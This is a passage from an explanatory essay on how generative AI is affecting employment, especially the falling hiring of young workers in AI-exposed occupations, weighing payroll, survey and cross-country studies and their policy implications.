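Thompson and Saccocio give two more recent examples. Taxi drivers' wages fell after GPS navigation removed the need to know a city, while proofreaders' wages rose after software took over their routine checking.

We can't tell from the MIT survey which of these patterns AI will produce, because it sorted tasks by how long they take, not by how much expertise they need within an occupation. A rising tide also differs from the computers of the 1980s because AI is getting better at the easy and hard parts of text-based work at the same time. Pay may then depend largely on what else the job involves. An electrician who lets AI write the quotes still needs an electrician's training, but an insurance claims handler who lets AI write the assessments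 may be left with phone calls that many more people could handle.

### What has happened to jobs so far

The most striking evidence of an effect concerns young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, use records from ADP, which runs payroll for one in six US workers. They compare occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

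The gap was 15% in the July 2025 data. It grew by almost half a percentage point a month over the first 32 months and by slightly over a third of a point a month over the next 11. This growth is gradual and has not accelerated along with AI's abilities.

It came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from employers letting people go. A sudden change in hiring can look gradual in employment data. If a firm suddenly stops replacing people who leave, and 15% leave each year, it still has 61 of every 100 employees after three years. The payroll shrinks smoothly and nobody loses a job, but the change is immediate for applicants.

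Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, part of it predates widespread use of generative AI, and it is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a rival explanation from Iscenko and Millet (2026). They found that job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, and think rising interest rates fit the timing better. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for exposure to higher rates or exclude technology firms and computer occupations. Interest rates could explain how the decline began, but they don't explain the past year of it well.

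Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in a national household survey and didn't find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Unemployment was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

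These results conflict less than they seem to, because a graduate who fails to get an analyst's job and works in a shop still counts as employed in the survey, while the payroll records show one fewer young analyst. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), supports this reading. Among graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and initial earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. If those majors produced a fifth of all graduates, the drop would lower overall graduate employment by only one percentage point, which a household survey could easily miss.

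European evidence also points to reduced hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. They also found that fewer contracts were ending, and that firms using AI intensively employed about as many people in total as other firms. Germany's ifo Institute reports in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) that employment of career starters is falling in highly exposed occupations while overall employment is stable.

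The study with the best claim to isolate AI's effect suggests that the effect is milder. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, combined 1.25 billion job postings with 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They used job advertisements to identify companies that had adopted generative AI, then compared those companies' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates of other companies. They looked at affiliates abroad because business conditions there are less likely to have driven the parent company's decision to adopt AI. Junior workers' share of the workforce fell at the adopters' affiliates, but mainly because the number of senior workers grew. Total employment may have grown slightly. The shift toward senior workers resembles what Autor and Thompson's theory predicts for pay and skill when AI takes the simpler tasks, but the theory also predicts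 fewer jobs. Multinational companies may not be typical employers, so the study doesn't rule out larger losses for young Americans.

Broader measures show little sign of job loss. In 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale examined how the mix of occupations in the US economy changed over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI were automating jobs at scale, the most vulnerable occupations should have lost workers, but the mix was broadly stable. The lab still found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis, based on data through 2024, that associates AI exposure with higher employment across sectors.

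The aggregate data show no sign of sudden job loss. Opportunities for young people in exposed occupations have declined gradually and fairly consistently, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause. This doesn't confirm the rising tide model, because the same decline could come from thousands of firms switching to AI abruptly at different times. It also doesn't show that the effects will stay gradual, since most firms may not yet have reached the point where they can stop checking AI's work.

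The concentration among young workers also complicates the policy lessons. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) argues that AI will affect workers unevenly and that governments should respond with targeted measures. Mertens and colleagues want policies for broad change. Both can be right, because AI can improve at nearly all text-based work while employers cut back mainly on new hires. Help for people starting their careers is justified now, but it shouldn't rely on finding them text-based work that AI can't do. For example, a retraining scheme might steer junior copywriters toward legal work because AI had its lowest success rate there in the MIT survey, but it already gave usable answers about half the time.
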